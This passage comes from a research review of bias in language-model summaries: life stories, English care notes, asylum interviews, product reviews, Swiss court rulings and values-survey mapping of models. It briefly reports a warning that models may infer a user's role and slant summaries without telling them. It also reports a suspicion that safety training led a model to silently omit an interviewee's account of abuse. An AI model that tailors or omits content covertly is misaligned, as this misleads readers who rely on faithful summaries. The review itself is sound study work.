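The clearest pattern is by gender. All three models summarized women more accurately than men and made them seem more competent. Readers found more gender stereotypes in the summaries of men, although the researchers had expected more about women. Racial stereotypes appeared only in summaries of Black interviewees. The racial gap in accuracy is less consistent, since only the larger Llama summarized white people more accurately.

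These figures are based on four people in each column. Two or three students rated each interview, and pairs of students gave the same rating 58% of the time. The larger Llama used more stereotypes than the smaller one, but one or two ratings could produce that difference. Based on this difference, Subbiah and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may learn subtler biases.

The students' ratings do not always agree with the formulas. For example, the warmth measure rose for Black men in all three models, but the students found the larger Llama's summaries less warm for Black people than for white people, and less warm for men than for women. Both results could be right, because the formula measures the change from the interview to the summary, while the students judged the summary's tone. The students also saw only the summaries written without the extra sentence, so they could not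 confirm the theme shifts.

Their written comments describe the errors better than the scores do. One Black interviewee had grown up in Black communities and had few positive encounters with white people. A summary described this as "hatred for white people". This is worse than an omission because it attributes to a real person a hostility not expressed in the interview. A psychologist who read only the summary might count that person as an example of racial hostility.

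Another man did well at school before family troubles contributed to an addiction. In the summary, his whole life had revolved around addiction, with no mention of his early success or the family troubles. Other summaries left out a brother's death or mentioned a father's murder only in passing. One woman spoke at length about being molested as a child, but her summary did not mention it. Subbiah and colleagues think that safety training may have caused the model to avoid the subject.

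The students had at first assumed that the summaries covered the whole interview, not just the life chapters, so the team dropped two questions about completeness and removed the comments affected by this misunderstanding. Complaints about missing emotional events were still common afterwards.

### A portrait in place of a statement

Social scientists often publish a positionality statement describing how their background may affect how they interpret other people's lives, so readers can consider what they might notice or miss. In one statement by psychologists from this team, the first author is an Indian American woman in her late twenties who has organized community discussions about race, and another author is a white man in his late sixties who grew up in a segregated Midwestern city.

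Because a model has no personal background to describe, Subbiah and colleagues propose a positionality portrait, a profile of how a model tends to interpret the people in a particular set of texts. The portrait is a grid with a column for each group and a row for each measure. A dark green tile means that the summaries raised a quality, such as warmth, more for that group than for each of the other three. A paler green tile means that they raised it more than for only one or two of the other groups, and a grey tile means that they did not raise it more than for any of them. For themes, green marks a rise when the prompt includes race and gender, and red marks a fall. Only statistically significant differences get a colour.

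The portrait has the advantage of reporting measured effects, whereas the human statement gives a biography and readers have to imagine its effects. Another team could run the same model on the same interviews and find the portrait wrong, but nobody could test from the statement alone whether growing up in a segregated city changed a psychologist's conclusions. However, a researcher's biography still applies to their next project, while a portrait describes one model with one prompt and one archive, so a new version of Llama would need a new portrait.

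The grid's colours for wording and emotion show only differences between groups, so they don't show an error that affects everyone equally. This gap is serious because the students complained most about painful events that the models omitted or played down. If a model did this equally to all four groups, its portrait would be entirely grey. Anyone adapting the portrait as a notice to users would need to add the average change for everyone.

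Subbiah and colleagues also did not score any human-written summaries with the same formulas, so the portraits cannot show whether a model is more biased than the psychologists it would replace.

### Do models drift towards an ideal?

The response sampling theory in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) is one possible explanation for the cheerful summaries. It proposes that when a model picks one answer from many possible ones, the answer mixes what is common with what the model treats as ideal. If asked how many hours of television a person watches, the model would give a number somewhat below the real average, because the number it treats as ideal is lower.

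The best evidence comes from an experiment about an invented hobby called "glubbing". The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, averaging about 45, with a grade beside each, and asked it to pick a sample number. They repeated this 100 times. The picks averaged 46.7 when long hours earned the best grades, 45.0 when the middle of the range did, and 36.5 when short hours did. GPT-4 could report the average correctly in every version, so it had not misread the numbers.

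Other models were less consistent. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, picked numbers above the average even when the grades favoured short hours.

Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested 500 real topics, from sugary drinks to parking tickets. They asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and a sample in separate conversations. In 304 of the 444 usable cases (68%), the sample fell on the ideal side of the average. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the share was 61% before post-training and 72% after it. This suggests that post-training strengthens a tendency already present in the base model.

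This evidence is weaker than it looks. For 40 topics from an earlier study of people, the paper prints the individual answers at a temperature of zero, and 37 of the 40 samples are either 2 or 3. The model gave 2,500 as the average number of calories a person eats in a day, 2,000 as the ideal and 4 as its sample. The scoring rule counts 4 as a move towards the ideal because both are below the average. If a model answers "3" to almost everything, its answers will appear to move towards the ideal whenever the average is above 3 and the ideal is below the average, as it is for lies, swearing and many other topics. The test on 500 topics used the same rule, so part of its 68% may have the same explanation, though the glubbing result does not have this problem.

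The experiment closest to the life stories used short descriptions, such as one of a 55-year-old grandmother who goes to casinos and rock concerts. GPT-4 rated each from 0 to 7 on how average it was, how ideal it was and how good an example of its kind it was. The grandmother scored 2.5 for average, 5.5 for ideal and 4.5 as an example. In 39 of 46 cases, the example rating differed from the rating for average in the direction of the ideal rating. The researchers call this an initial exploration. It is only indirect evidence about summaries because it tested how GPT-4 judges descriptions, not how it writes them.

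Even so, the theory fits several of the life-story results. A model with an ideal of how a life should go, in which people suffer, grow and end up grateful, would often list resilience and personal growth and say little about a murder. It could also produce differences between groups without treating them differently, as in the valence example, because stories further from the ideal would change more. But the theory does not explain why mentioning that a man is Black should make "personal growth" less common, which would require a separate ideal for Black men or a stereotype. It also does not explain the "hatred for white people" summary, which does not fit anyone's ideal.

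The prompt could also have made the summaries more positive, because the models had to describe how people find meaning in life and what their core values are. A model can hardly list grief or addiction as a core value, and a human assistant with the same instructions might also have focused on growth. Rerunning the models with a neutral request to summarize the interview would show how much of the effect comes from the prompt.

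Summaries may also use "resilience" simply because it is the most familiar word for the theme of a life story, rather than because it reflects an ideal. The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique meant to make AI responses* describes research in which human raters preferred familiar, typical answers, a preference that training then passes on to models. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models gave the same option more than 94% of the time when every option should have been equally likely.

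Stories of decline would help to distinguish the two explanations, familiarity and a pull towards the ideal, because their typical theme is loss while the ideal is recovery. Psychologists could first agree on the themes of each interview. If the models still identified recovery where the psychologists had found only loss, a pull towards the ideal would be a better explanation than familiarity.

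## Care notes, asylum interviews and reviews: summaries people act on

The summaries in the life-story study had no consequences for the Americans they described. In other settings, people use summaries to decide how much care a person gets, whether a refugee may stay or whether to buy a tablet. A biased summary affects such a decision only if it changes something from the source and that change influences the reader. Most research tests only for the change. The studies below examine gender, legal roles and positive or negative tone rather than cultural values, but their methods would work for cultural values too, and they show summaries in practical use.

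### Older people's care notes

When a social worker in England assesses an older person, they write a short description of that person's needs, which can affect the care services the person receives. Some councils now use language models to condense these notes, because a full file can span decades. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether changing only the person's sex would change the summary.

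Sam Rickman, of the London School of Economics, used a swap test on real notes from one London council. He had Llama 3 correct the spelling in each note and write a second version with the gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" and "her flat" became "Mr Smith" and "his flat". He left out notes about domestic violence and notes that would make little sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. He also discarded pairs whose sentences did not match in number and length. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them based on notes about women.

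Under the test's formal definition of fairness, changing only a person's gender should leave the probability of every possible output the same. Two summaries can still differ by chance, so Rickman compared word counts over thousands of summaries. He ran four models at six maximum lengths, and each model produced 3,702 summaries for each gender.

The summaries from BART and T5, both 2019 models, differed somewhat by gender. Of the two models from 2024, Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any measure, while Google's Gemma showed the most of the four.

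| Words in Gemma's summaries | Female versions | Male versions |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a broader pattern in which Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described a man as living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package, but described a woman with otherwise identical notes as independent despite her limitations. In another pair, it listed the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 but referred to the same conditions in the woman as "health complications".

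These pairs are more striking than the average difference. Gemma used physical health terms only about 5% more often for men and mental health terms about 8% more often. Because the models ran with some randomness, a single pair could differ for reasons unrelated to gender. The tests on groups of terms probably make the differences look more certain than they are, since they count every word as a separate observation even though six summaries came from each note. Rickman used a stricter test for individual words that accounted for the note, and he found a similar pattern in about 400 invented notes. The bias in this version of Gemma therefore seems real, though usually slight.

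Rickman checked whether any of 54 medical terms appeared in the summaries but not in the original notes, and found only 18 cases in nearly 1.6 million checks. Gemma was therefore mostly leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing men's, and a fact-checker would probably miss these omissions.

Automatic measures of tone could also mislead a council. They rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive, but a positive tone in a care record can hide need, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the summaries favour women. Scores from the two tools Rickman used were barely correlated (0.09). He rejected a third tool because it scored the original, unsummarized notes differently after the gender swap. A similar test of cultural bias should first check whether the measuring tool scores the original texts differently when the cultural details are swapped.

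Rickman argues that a manager who reads that a man is "unable" to do something may act sooner, or approve more care, than one who reads that a woman "requires assistance". An in-person visit should correct some false impressions, but he thinks it would be optimistic to expect it to correct them all. He did not measure any effect on real care decisions. An experiment could test for one by randomly giving care managers the male or female summary of the same note and asking how many hours of help the person needs.

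### Asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has tested a tool that summarizes asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. Its own evaluation, published in April 2025, found that the tool saved about 23 minutes per case. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the trial. Staff had mixed views of the tool's accuracy. These figures don't show whether summaries were more likely to change the meaning of an interview when the applicant came from a particular culture or spoke a particular language.

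That gap matters because a claim can depend on values the official does not share. Suppose a man says through an interpreter that he refused the marriage his father had arranged, that this dishonoured the family and that his uncles must now put it right. A summary might say that he left home to avoid an arranged marriage. This is true, but it omits the uncles' duty to the family as they see it, which is what puts him in danger. An official who read only the summary would think his claim was about a preference in marriage and miss his fear of violence.

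Rickman's swap test would be hard to use on asylum interviews. Changing an applicant's country also changes the strength of the claim, so the summaries should differ, just as notes about domestic violence might reasonably differ by gender. Researchers could instead keep the country and the facts fixed and vary how the applicant tells the story. He would state his fear directly in one version, and in the other it would emerge from what he says about his family's obligations. Asylum lawyers who had not seen the transcripts could then judge whether both summaries support the same claim.

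Interpretation complicates any such test because the interpreter may change the meaning before the model receives the transcript. Someone who speaks the applicant's language would need to compare the recording with the transcript before comparing the transcript with the summary. Otherwise, evaluators could mistake the interpreter's changes for the model's, or the reverse.

### Product reviews and news interviews

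Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often a summary's tone differed from its source's, and then whether the difference changed what people would buy. Their study covers both the step from source to summary and the step from summary to decision, though in a low-stakes setting.

They used 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change rate is the share of pairs with different labels:

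framing-change rate = number of summaries labelled differently from their source ÷ number of summaries

This idea of framing is narrower than the one in the rest of this report, because a summary that reverses the village council's priorities in a neutral tone would count as leaving the framing unchanged.

The study's first version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered four models. The researchers added Qwen3 and Gemma 3 after a peer reviewer asked about them.

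| Model | Reviews with changed framing | Interviews with changed framing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The average over the whole table is 26.4%. All six models are now old. GPT-3.5 is from the first generation of ChatGPT, the Llama and Phi models date from 2024, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 date from 2025. The two newest changed the tone of interviews most often, so the problem did not simply fade as models improved. But two models added late are weak evidence that it is growing.

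Most changes were partial. Among the four original models, the most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6% to 7% of summaries for three models and 21% for Phi-3. In interviews, most changes were between neutral and negative, in both directions. Complete reversals between positive and negative occurred in 2% to 4% of review summaries and less than 1% of interview summaries.

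Some of the changes may be labelling errors. In the researchers' check of 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' own star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of all texts at random, it would give different labels to about 15% of pairs whose tone was the same, which is close to the rate of changed labels for GPT-3.5 and both Llama models on reviews. The real effect is probably smaller, because when GPT-4o-mini mislabels a review, it is likely to mislabel the summary in the same way. The interviews had no star ratings to check against.

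The paper's main worked example shows how uncertain a label can be. A customer praises a Samsung tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage, battery and speakers, and says she is returning it. GPT-3.5's summary mentions what she enjoyed, lists the faults and says she will return it. The labeller called the review neutral and the summary negative. Many readers would call both negative and see little wrong with the summary.

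Telling a model to be unbiased did not reliably help. The researchers tried 18 remedies, including a prompt telling the model to preserve the original sentiment. With that prompt, Phi-3's rate for reviews fell from 34.5% to 25.5%, but the smaller Llama's rose from 14.9% to 24.0%. A developer who added such an instruction without testing it could make the summaries worse.

### What readers did with the summaries

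For the second step, the researchers recruited 70 people to read about products such as headsets and radios. Some read original reviews that were neutral or negative, while others read summaries that wrongly made those reviews positive. The researchers deliberately chose extreme cases, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. People said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading the summaries and 52% of the time after reading the reviews. In their published replies to peer reviewers, Alessa and colleagues add that the summaries raised the price people would pay by 4.5%.

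This is good evidence that a misleading summary can change a choice. However, the significance test for the purchases is less certain than it looks, because it treats all the choices as independent even though its result implies roughly 660 of them, or about nine per person. The choices were also hypothetical.

The paper's abstract says people were "32% more likely to purchase" after reading a model's summary. The figure is a difference of 32 percentage points, and it applies only to summaries selected because they wrongly made a review more positive. In the four original models, only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points, the average effect over all summaries would be about 1.3 points, and the more common change, from positive to neutral, would probably have the opposite effect. Even 1.3 points would be a lot of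 sales for a shop with millions of customers.

*Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on AI summaries of hotel reviews, reports that the summaries made hotels sound better than their reviews did, especially hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Sellers with the worst products may therefore gain the most. This could happen without the model favouring bad hotels, if it uses the same pleasant tone for every hotel, as in the life-story example.

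Where a summary appears on the page also affects its influence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people Amazon's AI summaries and customers' reviews in different orders. Whichever came first set people's opinion of the product. Reviews could still shift that opinion when read second, but summaries could not. A link to the full reviews beneath a summary may therefore help, if people follow it. Participants said they preferred reviews and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking users whether a summary swayed them would be a poor way to measure its influence.

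### Court rulings summarized for different lawyers

Any slant in the summaries discussed so far was accidental, but lawyers often want one. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, asked OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 to summarize 200 rulings of Switzerland's highest court. For criminal cases, the prompt named a judge, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer or no role. Prompts for private disputes used a similar set of roles, with lawyers for the two sides.

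The researchers had GPT-4o list the facts and the legal reasoning in each ruling. GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model then judged whether each item helped the defence and whether each summary included it. The balance score is:

balance = share of favourable items included − share of unfavourable items included

A score of +10 points means that favourable items were 10 percentage points more likely to be kept. The last row of the table covers summaries that legal experts wrote of the same rulings for a Swiss law blog.

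| Criminal cases, balance towards the defence (points) | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | +1.2 | +4.1 | −2.5 | −3.6 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 | +1.9 | −9.3 | −10.5 |
| Judge | +2.6 | +3.0 | −7.1 | −9.7 |
| No role | +4.7 | +4.8 | −4.4 | −6.1 |
| Human experts | +1.2 | +4.1 | −3.7 | −6.2 |

The role made some difference to the reasoning in a summary. As one would expect, summaries for defence lawyers were the most favourable to the defence and those for prosecutors the least. The differences for facts were small, and summaries with no role were more favourable to the defence than those for defence lawyers. Cho and colleagues conclude that models select content to suit a role, but their figures for reasoning in criminal cases support this better than their figures for facts.

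Three people with Swiss legal training saw a much larger difference than the formula showed. They read summaries of ten rulings, five of them criminal, and judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries. They agreed with each other only moderately. Their results most likely differ from the formula's because it counts which items a summary includes, while the readers also saw the surrounding arguments and the items' order and wording, which accounted for all the difference in the village example.

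The prompts also called for much of this slant. The defence prompt instructed the model to summarize the arguments that supported the client and rebut likely objections, while the prosecutor's instructed it to consider evidence on both sides, as Swiss law requires. A defence lawyer who uses the first prompt is asking for a one-sided summary, but it would be more worrying if a model produced one without being asked. Cho and colleagues warn that models may come to infer a user's role from earlier conversations and adjust their summaries without telling the user. A model could infer a user's country in the same way and reorder a text's values to match, but this study tested only roles named in the prompt.

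### Do people slant summaries less?

A peer reviewer of the study of reviews and interviews objected that people slant summaries too, as a council or a shop might also argue. Alessa and colleagues conceded that they had not compared the models' summaries with human ones. They replied that companies use models at a scale no human staff could match, so the practical question is whether the models' biases are acceptable.

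That answer works better for Amazon's review summaries than for the Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews. Nobody would pay people to summarize millions of product reviews. But asylum officials can read the interview transcript, as they did before the tool existed, so the fair comparison is between decisions made with the summary and decisions made from the full transcript.

The Swiss study is the only one of these with human summaries, and it gives some support to the objection. On facts, the experts' summaries had the same balance as the models' defence summaries, so human summaries do not score zero either. A model with no assigned role was more favourable to the defence than the experts were, by 3.5 points when GPT-4o scored the summaries and by 0.7 points when DeepSeek did. Both gaps are small compared with the variation in scores between combinations of models. But the experts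 were bloggers writing for the legal public, not for a client. To test whether a model slants its summaries more than an advocate would, researchers would need summaries from practising defence lawyers given the same instructions.

Social workers wrote the original care notes and may themselves have described women's needs more mildly than men's. The swap test can't detect this, because both versions of a note start from the same words, so it measures only the bias the model adds. If social workers do play down women's needs, Gemma's bias would add to theirs, and the combined bias would be larger than Rickman's figures.

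A model's slant can also spread further than a person's. A social worker who understates women's needs affects their own caseload, and a colleague with the opposite habit may offset some of the harm across the council. If the whole council uses Gemma, the same tendency enters every file. But a council can run a swap test on a model before buying it and choose one that passes, as Llama 3 did here. Testing staff the same way would take many social workers, each reading only one version of a note.

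## Placing models on a map of the world's values

A swap test can show that a model treats two groups differently, but not whose values its answers reflect. To find that out, researchers usually give the model a values survey and compare its answers with those of people in many countries. The most widely used version comes from Tao and colleagues, who plotted the answers of five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed this map, which places countries with similar values close together.

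### Ten questions and two axes

The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include trust, tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular ones. A position on the map depends on the answers to ten survey questions. Each question counts towards both axes but mainly affects one.

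| Question | Main axis | Answer that moves a point towards self-expression or secular values |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | Survival to self-expression | Very happy |
| Can you trust most people? | Survival to self-expression | Yes |
| Have you signed a petition? | Survival to self-expression | Yes |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Survival to self-expression | Always |
| What should the country's main aims be? | Survival to self-expression | Free speech and more say for the people |
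| How important is God in your life? | Traditional to secular | Not at all |
| Is abortion justifiable? | Traditional to secular | Always |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Traditional to secular | Not at all |
| Would more respect for authority be good? | Traditional to secular | No, bad |
| Which qualities should children learn? | Traditional to secular | Independence rather than obedience or faith |

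Tao and colleagues calculated the countries' positions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The combined data contain 393,536 responses from 2005 to 2022, and 107 countries and territories had usable answers to all ten questions.

The researchers then asked each model the same questions, preceded by the sentence "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They repeated the survey with nine similar openings, such as one that called the model a "world citizen". They tested GPT-3 with only the original opening because OpenAI withdrew the model before they could try the others.

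To turn ten answers into a point, the method starts by comparing each answer with the human average:

z = (model's answer − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

Suppose people rated the importance of God at 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. A model that answered 4 would have a z of −1. A weighted sum then combines the ten z values into one score for each axis:

axis score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

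The weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of questions on which people differ most. Each axis has its own ten weights, which depend only on the human answers. Two fixed formulas convert the scores into the map's units:

x = 1.81 × (self-expression score) + 0.38

y = 1.61 × (secular score) − 0.01

A country's point is the average of its respondents' points, and a model's point is its average over the ten openings. The distance between them is the length of a straight line on the map:

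d = √[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

In an invented example, a model is at (2.5, 0.6) and a country at (−0.5, −1.0). They are 3.0 apart on the first axis and 1.6 on the second, so the distance is √(9 + 2.56), or 3.4. If naming the country in the prompt moved the model to (0.3, −0.4), the differences would shrink to 0.8 and 0.6, and the distance to 1.0.

The map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models at the same point can answer several questions differently. None of the ten questions covers what grown children owe their parents, the main issue in the village council's statement. Others make little sense for a model, such as whether it has signed a petition, but its answers to them still affect its position on the map.

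The comparison is also uneven, because a country's point averages many people's answers while a model gives a single answer to each question. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) avoids this by asking each model how answers would be distributed across a population, then taking the average. It weights every component of an axis equally, which makes the calculation simpler and easier to check.

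### Where the GPT models landed

On the map, all five models were closest to the English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from the group labelled African-Islamic. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models consistently favoured self-expression but varied on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the world average.

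Tao and colleagues then tried cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as a person from a named country would. They changed the prompt's opening to describe an average human being who was born and lives in a given country, such as Thailand.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries with a closer match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
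| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

For Jordan, the prompt cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. But for 19% to 29% of countries, depending on the model, it failed to improve the match or made it worse. When GPT-4o answered as a Finn, its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and Switzerland and Luxembourg had similar increases. The model had started so close to these countries that almost any movement would have taken it further away. Still, a shift of more than two units suggests that it gave a caricature of the country's values. Taiwan's distance also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though GPT-4o had not started close to it.

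These models are now out of date, but the pattern gives developers a reason for caution. A product that automatically added each user's country to the prompt might serve Jordanians better and Finns worse.

### Country prompts on newer models

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of mentioning a country on four newer models. The user either said where they were from ("I am from Kenya"), asked the model to answer as if it were from that country, or asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The team used 101 questions from the World Values Survey, leaving out those about happiness and health because they do not suit a model. The tests covered 13 countries and seven languages.

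The researchers measured the gap between a model's answer and the full spread of answers in a country, instead of using the map. The gap runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1. When the prompt named no country, the average gaps were between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each prompt reduced them.

| Reduction in the gap | User names their country | Model answers as a resident | Model predicts a resident's answer |
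|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Three of the four models did best when they made predictions, so they seem to contain more information about a country's values than role-play reveals. But prediction reduced GPT-5.4's gap by only about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because a model gives one answer and people disagree. In an evenly divided country, like the one in the earlier example about caring for parents, any single answer would leave a gap of 0.5.

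People who want advice are more likely to mention their country in passing than to ask for role-play or a prediction. Passing mentions had the weakest effect in every model, and with Qwen they made the match slightly worse. This is not necessarily a fault, since a Kenyan who asks about a job abroad may not want the average Kenyan's answer.

As with GPT-4o, the prompts improved predictions most for countries whose values were far from the model's default, such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. Predictions improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's moved further from the values of all three.

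When given a country prompt, the models adjusted well on religion but poorly on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and did not reproduce the high trust that Chinese respondents report. A country prompt may therefore correct how a model represents a population's religious views but not its political views.

### Job titles in the prompt

Instructions for workplace tools may name a job but not a country. In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, including Llama 4 and Gemma 3, the ten map questions. They told each model it was an average person working in one of 234 occupations.

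Most occupations stayed on the self-expression side of the map, in a broadly Western region with Protestant Europe at its centre. Within that region, auditors, insurance underwriters and cybersecurity analysts moved towards the secular end, while pastors moved towards the traditional end. Police officers and judges moved towards the middle of the map. No occupation came close to the average position of the African-Islamic countries.

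A job title alone unsurprisingly left the models in the Western part of the map, since "accountant" doesn't suggest the values of a country such as Jordan. The shifts within that region matter more for decision support, because a company that tells a model to act as an auditor may unintentionally change the values behind the model's recommendations.

The study cannot show whether the shifts are accurate, because Eren and colleagues had no survey of real auditors or pastors to compare them with. They also used ChatGPT to draw up the list of occupations. The results describe the models' associations with each job, which could be stereotypes.

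### Retraining on survey answers

A developer can also train a model on a population's survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) did this in *Aligned but Flattened*, using six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and answers from 14 countries. Each prompt described a respondent's country, age, sex, education and other details, and the model had to give that person's answer.

The researchers scored the similarity of two answers on an ordered scale as follows:

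similarity = 1 − (number of steps between the answers ÷ largest possible number of steps)

Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the real people. Diversity is the average difference, or 1 − similarity, between the answers for people from different countries. The researchers multiplied both scores by 100.

Training raised alignment in all six models, by roughly 2 to 12 points. But diversity, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11 in every model. Real respondents scored 37.9 on diversity. They chose an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the trained models chose 1.1 to 1.7.

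Both results can be true when a model always gives the majority answer. Suppose 60% of people answer A and 40% answer B. A model that always answers A matches 60% of them. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, at random, matches 52% on average, although its answers have the same distribution as the population's. A developer who measured only alignment would choose the first model and lose the minority's view.

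The majority's choice does not explain every case, however. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models' answer is a safe compromise because it is close to most people's choices. This explanation does not fit their own formula, which gives "trust somewhat" a higher score (about 0.80) than "do not trust very much" (about 0.74).

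The losses can be severe for particular groups. The Qwen models' alignment with one type of Nigerian respondent fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Zhang and colleagues tested only one training method, on small models and fixed survey questions, so other methods might preserve more diversity.

Training can also move a bias from one group to another. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes an attempt to correct Bielik, a Polish model, for the five groups whose answers it matched worst. The training took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor and reduced the mismatch by 16.8%. The worst-matched groups were all American before training and all elderly Chinese afterwards. The researchers scored the models on only one question, about the importance of God, so the change may not extend to other values.

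### How steady are the answers?

All these measurements assume that a model's answers reflect the model more than the form of the survey. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For 180 questions, they changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or by asking for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of answers from different countries.

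The models' preferences were also inconsistent in a simulated hiring task. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite technology workers' cover letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked the models which version they preferred. Having to explain a choice before making it significantly changed the preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. So did comparing the letters side by side instead of rating them separately, though not on the same three dimensions. Preferences on hierarchy changed significantly only with the number of points on the rating scale.

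Khan and colleagues then asked whether a model's alignment on a few values predicts its alignment on others. They grouped 65 countries by all six dimensions, using the answers that models gave on each country's behalf, and checked whether fewer dimensions would produce the same groups. With only one or two dimensions, the match was little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem applies to summarizing any culture in a few numbers and isn't specific to models. The test of the models is also hard to interpret because each model answered for a different 13 countries, so some of the differences between countries may be differences between models.

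To test steering, Khan and colleagues told models to answer as people from 15 countries. The models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries were from one another. A prompt tuned by a computer program on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.9. They conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a population's views than a prompted model is. That may be too harsh, because the human figures summarize many people, and one real person's answers would also be further from the national figures than those figures are from each other.

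A survey's form can create a result, and the clearest example concerns the value of human lives. In earlier research, GPT-4o had to choose between saving people in different countries, and its choices ranked nationalities. Khan and colleagues got a similar ranking with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. The forced choices might still reveal a slight preference, but reporting only the ranking would be misleading.

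### Noise and the map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, applied similar checks to the map itself. They gave the ten questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. To measure random variation, they asked each question ten times with the same prompt. To measure sensitivity to wording, they used 30 openings in neutral, friendly and combative tones. They then compared both with the differences between models:

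noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over wordings) ÷ spread between models

If a model's answers on the importance of God had a standard deviation of 0.5 across repeated runs and 1.0 across wordings, and the average answers of different models had a standard deviation of 1.2, the ratio of noise to differences between models would be (0.5 + 1.0) / 1.2 = 1.25. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences a researcher wants to detect.

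The ratio was above 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs that could be scored. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38. Newer or larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, compared with only two for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratio was above 1 on only one question, yet the model changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

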